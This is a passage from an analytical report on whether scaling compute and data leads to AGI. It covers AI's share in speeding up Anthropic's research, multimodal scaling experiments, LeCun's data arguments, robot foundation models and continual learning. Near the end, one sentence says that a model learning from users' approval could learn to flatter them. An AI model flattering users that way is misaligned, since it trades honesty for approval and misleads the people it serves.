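Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips for their experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

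progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both double, progress doubles too, and the extra labour accounts for 55% of the increase. AI accounts for less than that if some of the extra labour comes from hiring. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the speed-up below half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because compute used for experiments isn't counted in the total for a final training run. But Anthropic may have bought the extra research compute because AI was useful, which would again make the two causes hard to separate.

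If Anthropic's progress sped up simply because it adopted large-scale RL for reasoning a year after OpenAI, as nostalgebraist suggests, AI assistance may explain little of the speed-up. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much.

METR saw evidence that might settle this, but readers can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic told METR that it was withholding confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. According to Cotra, the missing parts included METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continuing speed-up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much". The index provides public support for the finding that capability sped up, but accepting the 80% share largely requires trusting METR's judgement.

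### Does scale produce the methods?

Progress through better methods is consistent with the weak version of the scale claim, which allows any improvement to prediction or learning from reward. The methods in these studies all improve at least one of these.

The strong version of the claim explains past progress poorly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, an LSTM would have needed about 350 times as much compute as an early transformer to match its performance. If compute grew fivefold a year, someone who decided in 2016 that LSTMs needed only more compute would have been delayed by more than three and a half years, and the delay would have lengthened as training runs grew. People who think today's transformers need only more compute could be making the same mistake, since a better architecture may still be undiscovered.

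Scale helps researchers find better methods. Experiments need chips, and a method that works only in large models may look worthless in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because runs were getting larger. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed size instead.

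If METR is right, large models now also help find the methods. Scale could then be enough to reach AGI indirectly, because developers could scale up today's models until those models invent whatever is missing. But this differs from the premise that nothing is missing. If Claude discovered a replacement for the transformer and the replacement reached AGI, compute would have led to AGI, but the premise would still be false.

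The public evidence for this route is mostly about AI helping people with well-specified research, although Anthropic's staff described early signs of more independent work in parts of model training. Speeding up well-specified research may bring many small improvements. But in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a single change of architecture accounted for 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, and METR's published findings don't show whether AI help has made another change that large more likely.

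## Training one model on text, images, audio and video

Training a language model on images or video as well as text gives it visual skills and only slightly weakens its text skills. So far it has barely improved the model's reasoning in words, except on problems about space. This only modestly supports the premise that audio, video and real-world data supply what text lacks. However, the evidence comes mostly from small models, and the main experiment with speech measured only prediction error.

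### From pixels and sound waves to tokens

Inside a transformer, each text token is a list of numbers called a vector, so a picture or a recording has to become a sequence of vectors too. For pictures, a developer can build a vocabulary by using a separate network to compress each image into a grid of vectors and replace each vector with the closest entry in a fixed list. The model then processes and predicts these entries as if they were words. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues turned each image into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. They turned speech into 50 tokens a second from a list of 2,000, so a minute of speech took 3,000 tokens, while a transcript would need about 200.

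Replacing each vector with the nearest entry on the list loses detail, so many newer models skip the list. They split the image into square patches, and one learned layer turns the colours in each patch directly into a vector. With patches 32 pixels wide, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 256 vectors. But without a list of possible patches, the model can't assign a probability to each one. Some developers therefore train the model to predict only the words around the pictures. Others use diffusion, in which the model learns to recover an image from random noise.

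Models usually process video as a series of still images, often one per second or fewer. At that rate, the images can show a glass on the table and then pieces on the floor, but not the fall.

### Joining finished parts or training from scratch

The usual way to build a multimodal model is to join a trained language model and a trained image network with a small connecting layer, then train the result on images paired with text. This reuses expensive training, but the two parts first learned separately from different data. A native multimodal model instead learns from every kind of data from the start.

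*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared two designs using 457 models trained at Apple and the Sorbonne. Some models had a separate image network ("late fusion"), while others fed image patches almost directly into the main transformer ("early fusion"). In both designs, ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11%, much as Kaplan's team had found for text. Early fusion reached the same loss with fewer parameters, less memory and shorter training. Starting from a language model already trained on 2 trillion tokens gave better results at first than training a native model, which learns from text and images from the start. With enough training the native model caught up, which took fewer than 100 billion tokens on image captions.

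These results favour the idea that one transformer can learn from every type of data, without components designed specially for vision. However, they concern loss, and don't show whether training on images made a model better at reasoning about other subjects.

### What text leaves out

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls text a lossy compression of reality and argues that models trained on text miss much of the physics, geometry and causality of the world. For example, a recipe that tells the cook to fold in the flour doesn't describe the motion, because most readers have seen or felt something like it.

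Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, is one of the senior researchers behind that work. He has long made the case with some arithmetic. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second:

58 million seconds × 2 million bytes a second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

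A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. An earlier version of the comparison assumed ten bytes a second per optic nerve fibre and a smaller training set, and estimated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the model. In both versions, the child has taken in all this data without reading, and has learned physical skills such as carrying a cup across a room.

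LeCun concludes that text alone won't lead to human-level intelligence. He also thinks that predicting every pixel is the wrong way to learn from video. A language model can give a probability to each of 100,000 possible tokens, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a street scene. Most of the differences between those frames, such as the exact position of every leaf, don't matter. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the video into an abstract summary that can omit irrelevant details, and another predicts the summary of a missing or future part.

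By the test used in this report, giving a model a better target for prediction is ordinary engineering rather than a new principle, because the model still learns by predicting its data. LeCun could therefore be right about pixels, and the weak version of the scale claim could still be true. His wider plan, in which a system uses such predictions to choose its actions, is harder to classify.

### How much is a picture worth?

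LeCun's arithmetic treats all bytes as equally informative, which is its weak point. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, measured how much a picture helps a model predict its caption. When the model could see a 32 by 32 pixel picture, its loss on the caption was about 8 nats lower than when the picture was blank (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Their best models had a loss of 3.4 nats per word, so the picture gave the model as much information about the caption as two to three words of text contain.

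Such a picture takes up 3,072 bytes, while two or three words take up about 14. Text was therefore roughly 200 times as informative per byte. If the same ratio applied to the child's visual input, its 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes would be as informative as about half a trillion bytes of text, far less than a language model is trained on.

That discount is probably too harsh. The pictures were tiny, many captions had little to do with them, and a caption covers only a small part of what a picture can teach. The eye also compresses visual information before it reaches the optic nerve. LeCun's answer to the general point is that repetition in visual data is useful because it lets a learner find patterns. Still, the measurement shows why counting bytes can't settle the matter.

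The same experiments also support LeCun's complaint about pixels. Henighan's team estimated that a 32 by 32 photograph contains about 6,800 nats of information that no model could predict, hundreds of times more than the picture revealed about a caption. Most of the effort in training a model to predict pixels goes to detail of this kind. But the model also learns something useful. When Henighan's team trained their image models further to label photographs, labeling kept improving with model size even after the loss on pixels had almost stopped falling.

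People who can neither see nor hear are another problem for LeCun's comparison. Helen Keller lost both senses at 19 months, yet she earned a university degree and wrote a dozen books. Her case suggests that high-level reasoning doesn't need anything like 10¹⁴ bytes of visual input. It doesn't show that text is enough, because Keller could touch things, move around and learn from what happened when she acted, which a language model trained only on text can't do.

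### Kinds of data that compete and then help

Henighan's team had shown that one transformer design, with small adjustments, could learn from images, video, captioned pictures or mathematics problems, and that loss fell along a similar curve in each case. It was still unclear what would happen when a single model had to learn several kinds of data at once.

Aghajanyan's team ran more than 250 experiments to find out, with models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters and seven kinds of data, including speech, code and molecules. For two kinds of data, *i* and *j*, they fitted this formula:

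L(i, j) = ½ [L(i) + L(j)] − C + A/N^α + B/D^β

The first term is the average loss of two models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most that training on both kinds together can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the increase in loss from sharing one model, which shrinks as the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D, grow. The shared model does better than separate models only once that increase is smaller than C.

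For speech and text, the predicted crossover was at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. The team then trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and its average loss was lower than that of separate models, as predicted. Training at the crossover takes about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. If the formula holds for larger models, competition between speech and text should have stopped being a serious problem years ago.

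This is a success for scale, because increasing size alone made training on speech and text together help instead of hurt. But Aghajanyan and colleagues measured average loss across speech and text, so the model may have improved mainly at predicting speech. They also didn't test whether it reasoned better.

The pairing of data across media matters as well as the amount. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, gave small networks a row of handwritten digits and a recording of spoken ones. The network had to produce four digits: one it could get from the image alone, one from the recording alone, one from either, and one that required both because it was the final digit of the sum of a written number and a spoken one. Extra unpaired images or recordings helped with the first three but never with the sum. The network learned the sum only from paired examples, and only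 after seeing at least 2,900 different pairs and about 40,000 pairs in all, counting repeats. With fewer, its answers on the sum were no better than guesses.

These networks were tiny, and a large language model may need fewer direct pairings because it has already learned so much. But if the result carries over, a model won't learn how video and text connect from vast amounts of silent video and unrelated text. Film with its own soundtrack has an advantage because its images and sound are already paired.

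### Does seeing help a model reason in words?

The best way to test the premise is to add visual data to a model's training, then check whether the model has improved on any text-only task. Several experiments in 2026 came close to this.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and others on the same amount of text plus an equal amount of visual data. The model trained on text and video predicted ordinary web text slightly better than the text-only model. On a different collection of writing, every multimodal model did a little worse. Captioned images did more harm than video, which the researchers suspect is because captions don't read like normal prose. Overall, text prediction stayed about the same when video doubled the training data.

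Most of the benefit went to visual tasks. Adding text to a fixed amount of visual data made the model better at generating images. Training on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures plus 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text also made it better at answering such questions than training on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Broad training therefore helps with a narrow visual task, even when much of it is text.

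*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how adding images to the training data changes the compute a model needs to reach a given text loss. The largest mixture had 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens. To match the text loss of a text-only model, it needed about 10% less compute for text, but the multimodal data used an extra 27% of the text-only model's compute, so the total rose by 17%. Each unit of compute used on multimodal data therefore saved a little over a third of a unit on text.

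Even that small saving may have come from the text accompanying the images. Later, in *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models at six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters (the ones used for each token). Both models in a pair read the same text and captions in the same order, but for one of them, identical blanks replaced every image patch. Loss on ordinary text differed by about a tenth of a percent at most, and by almost nothing on average. Scores on 15 general language tests were also about the same.

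Epoch AI counts a visual token as equal to a text token when it estimates the data supply, but in these experiments the images themselves were of almost no value for predicting text.

Spatial reasoning was the exception. On 15 tests that described positions, routes and arrangements entirely in words, the largest model trained with pictures scored 44.3%, while its counterpart trained without them scored 39.9%. The advantage lasted throughout training for locating objects, following routes and planning moves, but not for geometry or everyday physics. Wu's July experiments had found a similar benefit on written mazes and maps, and that benefit grew with model size.

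This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn something from pictures and use it in text, but the effect is small. Increasing model size alone raised the blind models' score from 15.1% to 39.9%, more than five times the gain from sight. The gain from sight also varied, from 3.6 points for the second-smallest model to about 1.2 for two of the larger ones and 4.4 for the largest. On the hardest planning problems, stacking five to twelve blocks, the sighted model solved 64 of 385 and the blind one 50. There was only one pair of models at each size, so some of this could be luck.

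Video had much the same effect in an experiment at Meta. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) further trained Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained language model, on 7 million silent, uncaptioned clips. As in LeCun's approach, the model learned to predict a summary of the next patch rather than its pixels. They then trained this model and a copy without the video training to answer questions about images.

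| Average score, % | Original model | Image training only | Video, then image training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video tests | – | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| Image tests | – | 48.7 | 53.8 |
| Text tests | 51.4 | 48.0 | 48.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.4 | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | 38.9 | 23.9 | 29.4 |

The first column shows that video only reduced the harm to the model's reasoning from the image training, which contained no pure text. The last two columns alone could suggest that video improved the model's reasoning. Even the reduction in harm is uncertain, because two runs of the same image training from the same starting point differed by 11.7 points on BBH, twice the apparent benefit of video.

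The visual gains are more convincing, since the model improved on all four video tests and all ten image tests. But nearly all of the improvement came in the first 30% of the video training, which is a poor sign for the hope that more raw video will keep improving models as more text has. However, the clips showed only one frame every five seconds, so they contained little information about how things move. Hwang and colleagues also didn't shuffle the frames, which would have shown whether the model learned anything from their order.

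All of these models are far smaller than the ones people use. The benefits of training on visual data might grow with scale, just as the harm from mixing speech and text shrank in larger models. The maze results are weak evidence for this. Nobody has published a similar comparison of frontier models trained with and without visual data.

### Do video models learn how the world works?

Training on video could also teach a model to predict what will happen next, an ability that text tests don't measure. Tong and colleagues tested this with recordings from robots' cameras. They gave the model four frames and a movement written as text, and it generated the next view. To reach a goal, the system generated the views along 120 possible routes and chose the route whose final frame looked most like the destination.

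Training on half navigation recordings and half ordinary video produced better routes than training on twice as many navigation recordings. In a separate test with 200 billion training tokens, the model did about as well with 1% navigation data as with much more. It also responded sensibly to instructions such as "get out of the shadow!", though the researchers showed only examples and gave no success rate. Ordinary video had taught the model most of what it needed to predict the effect of a movement. This is good evidence that visual data from one task can help a model with another visual task.

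Predicting the view from a moving camera doesn't require much physics, though. For a harder test, described in the 2024 paper *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, researchers at ByteDance trained video generators on simulated balls that moved, fell and collided according to known laws. The generators did well when speeds and sizes were similar to those in training. Outside that range they failed, and larger models and more data didn't help. They seemed to imitate the closest example they had seen instead of applying a law. But they got better at new combinations of familiar elements when the training data included more combinations.

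A year later, Google DeepMind reported in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that its generator Veo 3 could do visual tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. Given a picture and an instruction, it could mark the edges of objects, complete symmetrical patterns and find a path through simple mazes, and it was much better at this than its predecessor, Veo 2. Some of this success may come from a language model that rewrites the user's instructions before they reach the generator.

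The two results are compatible. A large share of the world's video includes something similar to most everyday situations, so a generator trained on it can succeed without learning the underlying law. That may be enough for a robot in a kitchen, but it would be less useful to a scientist predicting what happens under conditions that nobody has filmed. Neither project tested whether learning from video improved reasoning in text.

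### "AGI Is Not Multimodal"

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues that adding more kinds of data to today's models is "sure to fail in the near term" as a route to AGI. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of AGI, since his includes physical tasks such as repairing a car and untying a knot, while the one used here covers only cognitive tasks. But he also thinks current models understand less than they appear to, which would matter under either definition.

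In his view, a language model can work by using an enormous collection of rules about symbols. People know how big fridges and apples are, so they know that a fridge doesn't fit in an apple. A model could learn instead that nobody writes "the fridge is in the apple". His best example is a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which suggested it had learned a model of the game. Later analysis found that the transformer used rules of thumb about the order of moves, some of which don't hold in every game.

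Wu's block-stacking problems are a fair test of this, because a solver has to keep track of which block is on which, and a single illegal move means failure. The blind model solved 21% of them, so text alone had taught it to keep track of some arrangements. The sighted model solved 27.6%, but many of its failures came from trying to pick up a block with another on top of it. It seems to have learned a patchy set of rules rather than a reliable picture of the blocks. The largest of these models had only 3 billion active parameters, so the results don't settle whether this limit is permanent.

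Spiegel's second complaint is that developers design models to process text and images separately and then force them into a shared space, which he argues cuts the natural links between them. He would prefer a single system that perceives everything, with any specialisation emerging by itself.

Spiegel's criticism was reasonable for models made by joining separately trained parts, but native models have since moved in the direction he recommends through ordinary engineering on a transformer. Early fusion uses the same transformer for words and pictures and performs at least as well as joining separate parts. Shukor and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models worked better when they learned which experts should handle each token than when fixed rules separated images from text. In a similar model by Tong and colleagues, some experts came to specialise in text and others in images without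 a rule requiring it, and the model used much the same experts to interpret a picture as to create one. Their model still relied on a separately trained image network, so it met only part of Spiegel's demand.

He also argues that models copy concepts that people have already formed and never learn to form their own. In 2026, OpenAI reported new solutions to open mathematics problems, which count against the strongest version of this argument because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. But the solutions don't show that a model can invent a useful concept from a few experiences, as people do, and none of the multimodal experiments tested that.

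These experiments don't address the essay's argument about action. Spiegel thinks intelligence has to develop through interaction with the world, and that nobody has the data to train a model on such interaction at scale. A model can watch a video of a cup falling after somebody pushes it, but the model can't push the next one more gently to see what changes.

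## Learning from robots and from interaction with the world

Robot models get better at physical work as developers train them on more recordings of it, and the newest can attempt simple tasks they weren't trained to do. This is good evidence that more data improves physical skill, but much weaker evidence that real-world data supply what text lacks, because none of the robot projects described here tested whether physical experience improves a model's reasoning about anything else. Most of these models also learned from recordings of people's actions and had little chance to learn from the consequences of their own actions.

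### Why acting differs from watching

When a model learning from text or video makes a wrong prediction, the mistake doesn't change the data that comes next. A robot that misjudges the position of a cup may knock it over, and then it has to deal with a spilled drink that may appear nowhere in its training data. Mistakes can therefore build up. Suppose stacking two blocks takes 400 commands, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a way the robot can't recover from. The robot will fail about a third of the time.

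A robot can also try things and see what changes, which Spiegel considers essential to intelligence. But developers mostly train robots by imitation. People steer a robot, or do the task themselves while wearing sensors, and the model learns to predict the recorded movements. Unlike ordinary video, these recordings include the actions, but the model didn't choose them. Reinforcement learning would let it learn from its own actions, but imitation is much easier to scale because it is ordinary pretraining with a new kind of token.

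### Turning movements into tokens

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) described each movement of a robot's gripper with seven numbers, three for position, three for angle and one for how far it opens. Each number's range was divided into 256 steps. If the range runs from −1 to 1, a value of 0.5 becomes step 192. The paper's larger model wrote the seven step numbers as text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127", and software turned the text back into a movement. A model that already handles language and images needs no new parts to produce such a string.

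Writing out every number is too slow for more complicated robots. The household robots in Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) have at least 18 controls and receive 50 commands a second, which would take about 900 tokens a second. During pretraining, the company compresses short stretches of movement into fewer tokens. It then adds a smaller network that refines random numbers into a smooth movement in ten steps. These changes count as engineering, because the model still learns by predicting recorded data.

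### Gato and the first pooled robot data

Gato, DeepMind's 2022 model, learned its games and movements mainly from recordings of specialised programs. With 1.2 billion parameters, it reached at least half of the specialists' score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, according to Reed and colleagues. It played 23 Atari games at least as well as an average person. A model of the same size trained only on Atari reached that level in 44 games, so sharing one network among so many tasks reduced Gato's Atari performance.

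Gato's skills carried over unevenly to new tasks. Reed's team kept four tasks out of training, then gave smaller versions of Gato a few examples of each. Training on all the other data helped most with swinging a pole upright and with a simulated assembly task. Training only on text and images made the assembly task harder to learn, but helped the model find its way around a 3D world. In a boxing game, a network with no previous training did better than the others. The best result came from a real robot arm that had only stacked red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

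*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato didn't yet fully benefit from sharing one model across tasks. But DeepMind kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time. By the usual formula, its training took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Larger versions of Gato did better than smaller ones, so its mixed results are weak evidence of what a much bigger model would do.

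Open X-Embodiment pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded attempts by 22 types of robot. On four of five small datasets, a model with 35 million parameters trained on part of this collection did better than the methods developed by the datasets' creators. But on Google's own large dataset, pooling lowered the small model's success rate from 92% to 73%, while a model with 55 billion parameters scored 91%.

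The larger model also transferred skills between robots. O'Neill and colleagues tested a Google robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. A model trained on the Google robot's data succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 76% for one trained on the pooled data. Removing the other robot's dataset from the pool lowered the rate to 43%, so that robot's data accounted for much of the gain. Pooling made almost no difference with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where success stayed at about 61%.

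Pretraining on text and images from the web mattered even more. Of two otherwise identical models with 5 billion parameters, the one with web pretraining succeeded on 49% of the transferred skills and the one without it on none. Knowledge from the web therefore helps robots, but the premise about real-world data also requires physical experience to improve general reasoning, which Open X-Embodiment didn't test.

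### Working in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, plus data from other robots and the web. In three homes that were not in the training data, robots running the model put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, tasks that took two to five minutes.

To test whether variety mattered, the company trained versions on data from between 3 and 104 places while keeping the number of different examples the same. Performance in new places generally improved as the number of training places grew. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. This counts against treating scale as only the amount of data, since another hour of data from the same kitchen helps less than an hour from a new one.

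Its successor, described in Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), can combine skills in new ways. The company had never trained it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, but the model did part of the task after a few false starts, and did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Researchers searched the training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some related material in a public dataset. They couldn't be sure they had found everything, and it is hard to establish that a task is new to any model trained on so much data.

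π0.7 also folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its shirt-folding data came from smaller ones. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten people who were experienced with the smaller robots succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the same arms. On unfamiliar tasks in general, its success rates were 60% to 80%, compared with more than 90% on many familiar ones.

### A scaling law for hands

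Generalist, another robotics company, has made the strongest claims about scale. It trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of people's manual work in homes, warehouses and workplaces. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, the company reported that error in predicting the next movement follows a power law:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, D_c is a constant, and α sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes 4 times as much data if α is 0.5, but 1,024 times as much if α is 0.1, and Generalist doesn't give α in its text. The formula also has the error approaching zero as data grows, so it can't hold indefinitely if people's movements are partly unpredictable.

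Model size mattered here too. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as training continued, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving. Generalist suggests that physical skill needs a larger minimum model size than language does. That is possible, but the evidence comes from a few models from one company.

GEN-1 followed in April 2026, trained on more than half a million hours. Generalist gave comparable success rates for three tasks, each after about an hour of practice data from the robot itself:

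| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is good evidence that pretraining helps. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 had more data and compute, but also better pretraining methods, reinforcement learning, human guidance and new techniques for running the model. Generalist says that not every task it tried reached 99%.

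In August 2026, GEN-1.5 produced a surprise closer to GPT-3's. A person does a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, taking 3 to 12 seconds, and the recording goes into the model's 30-second memory. The robot then tries the task without further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% on ten simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. Generalist had not trained the model to learn from demonstrations in this way. In another test, researchers briefly trained it to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave it a dustpan. It lifted the block with the dustpan and tipped it into the bowl.

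Li (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Ted Xiao, who previously worked on Google DeepMind's robot models, considers this the best result so far on a goal roboticists have pursued for years, and that it reminded him of first using GPT-3. As with GPT-3, an ability that nobody designed appeared after a lot of varied pretraining, which supports the claim that scale is enough. But Generalist changed the architecture and algorithms several times during the eight months of pretraining, so GEN-1.5 isn't a clean test of the effect of data alone. All of these success rates also come from the companies that sell the GEN and π models.

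### Half a million hours is still not much

Half a million hours of robot data is about 31 times as long as a four-year-old child has been awake. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens per second of video, it comes to about 40 billion tokens, while the largest known text datasets of 2024 had 15 trillion, about 375 times as many. Recording every movement separately would raise the robot total, but much of the added data would be repetitive because successive movements are so similar.

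In late 2025 Generalist was collecting about 10,000 hours of robot data a week. At that rate, matching 15 trillion tokens of text would take more than 350 years. If the dataset doubled every year, it would take less than nine years. Robots in ordinary use could also supply the data. A thousand robots working around the clock would record almost 9 million hours a year, and about 22,000 could match the text in one year.

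Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) explains why this hasn't happened. People won't buy a robot until it is useful, and developers need data from many robots to make it useful. Car makers avoided this problem because people bought and drove cars long before cars could drive themselves. Dream Labs hopes to avoid the problem with a model that works on robots it wasn't trained on, and with two-armed robots that now cost as little as $2,000.

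### Simulators and learned world models

Simulation is the usual substitute for real experience. A program calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, so thousands of copies can practise at once, faster than real time and without breaking anything. In 2025 researchers trained walking controllers on about 1,000 simulated robot bodies with different shapes and joints. Training on more bodies improved the controllers' performance on unfamiliar ones more than extra training on the same bodies did, and the best controller also worked on real robots. Simulators are less reliable for cloth, liquids and soft objects, whose movements are hard to calculate accurately.

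GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated data, but researchers could record a demonstration in a simulator, place it in the model's memory and have a real robot copy it. For some tasks, developers may therefore be able to use simulators to create demonstrations without a robot or a person's hands.

A learned world model is a network that predicts what will happen next, replacing hand-written rules of physics. π0.7 uses a small one to generate a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the next step, and the robot then tries to make its surroundings match. The pictures helped most when an instruction contradicted patterns in the training data. For example, the data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back, and π0.7 needed the pictures to do the reverse. The world model could generate the right picture because it had learned from a vast number of images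 on the web.

Several companies are now trying to combine world models and robot control more closely. Runway's *Praxis-1*, for example, adapts a model pretrained on video to control real robots.

Practising inside a world model is a practical way for a robot to turn passive video into skill, but unlike real experience, the model can only recombine what it learned from its training data. If it wrongly predicts that a wet glass is easy to grip, the robot will learn a grip that fails on real wet glasses. Only contact with the world can correct such errors, and the failures of ByteDance's video generators on simulated balls suggest these errors may be common in unfamiliar situations.

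### The era of experience

David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and its successors, which became better than any person by playing against themselves. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the next generation of AI will reach superhuman ability the same way, by learning mainly from experience. They expect future agents to learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, to act on the world directly, and to be rewarded for measurable results rather than a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness assistant might follow someone's sleep, heart rate and activity for months and learn which advice improved them. They also say that agents may develop ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought.

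One of the essay's examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Experience can therefore produce far more data than people have written, at least where a computer can check the result.

TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports that Silver and Sutton also think progress from human data alone is slowing. That looked more plausible in April 2025 than it does now, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026. But their argument doesn't depend on a slowdown, because even if training on text keeps improving models, text contains little about what nobody has tried yet.

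Investors take the idea seriously. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

### More data or a new way of learning?

Supporters of the scale claim can reasonably treat experience as another kind of data. An agent uses compute to generate data by acting, so the supply grows with the hardware and doesn't run out as text might. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to *The Bitter Lesson*. In his lecture slides, Sutton describes AI's reluctant move towards experience as a way to make AI "more grounded, learnable, and scalable".

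The reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models already relies partly on learning from interaction. A model writes a program, runs it, and tries again if it fails. The rapid progress in mathematics and programming since 2024 is better evidence for the value of learning from experience than anything robots have done so far. It also suggests that, for AGI in the cognitive sense, interacting with computers may be more useful than interacting with the physical world.

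But the essay counts against the strong version of the scale claim. Developers today train a model, stop training, and release it. Silver and Sutton want an agent that never stops learning, and more compute alone doesn't turn a fixed model into such an agent. If developers can get there by collecting a model's experience and retraining it every few weeks with existing methods, continual learning is an engineering problem. If an agent has to learn lasting lessons from a single event while keeping everything it already knew, and no amount of retraining produces that ability, continual learning requires a new principle.

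Slow feedback is a separate difficulty. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but a company takes years to find out whether its strategy worked, and even then it can't easily tell which decision was responsible. More chips don't shorten that wait. Learned world models could help if they predict people and markets well enough, which is much harder than predicting how a shirt will fold.

In August 2026 Sutton again argued for agents that keep learning from the world they work in. eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast* presented GEN-1.5, released a day later, as an example. GEN-1.5 only loosely fits his description, because it learned its basic skills from recordings of people and loses a task it picked up from a demonstration once the demonstration leaves its memory.

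### Why models stop learning after training

A language model has the same limitation. It can use a correction for the rest of a conversation because the correction is part of its input, but its weights don't change. In the next conversation it will make the same mistake, unless software has saved a note of the correction and adds it to the new input.

The main technical obstacle is forgetting. A network stores everything in the same weights, so adjusting them for a new task can damage old abilities. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, became much worse at school mathematics when Hwang's team trained it on images. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old material into the new training, as Physical Intelligence did when it kept web data in the last stage of training *π0.5*. That works for occasional updates, but repeating it after every new experience takes a lot of compute.

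Feedback is another problem, because outside training the model may never find out whether its legal advice was right, and learning from users' approval could teach it to flatter them. Developers also test a model before release, and if its weights kept changing afterward, the test results would be for an earlier version.

Robot companies have tried several partial solutions. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence described a system that gives robots a longer memory of what they have done, which lets them carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. Generalist made small updates to its model GEN-1.5, using ten training steps and five minutes of data for each task. This raised the average success rate from 59% to 83% and changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that the model already had most of the ability it needed. Each task's update started from the original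 model and moved the weights in a different direction, so the result doesn't show whether one model could learn ten tasks in a row and still perform the first.

Physical Intelligence has come closest to having robots learn from their own experience. It used reinforcement learning to improve its π*0.6 models as robots practised making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. It then added recordings of that practice, including failures, to the training data for π0.7, labelling them for speed, quality and mistakes so that the model could learn from bad attempts without copying them. As a result, π0.7, a single general model, matched the success rates of the specialised π*0.6 models and sometimes worked faster. Without the labels, adding lower-quality recordings of laundry folding could make the model worse.

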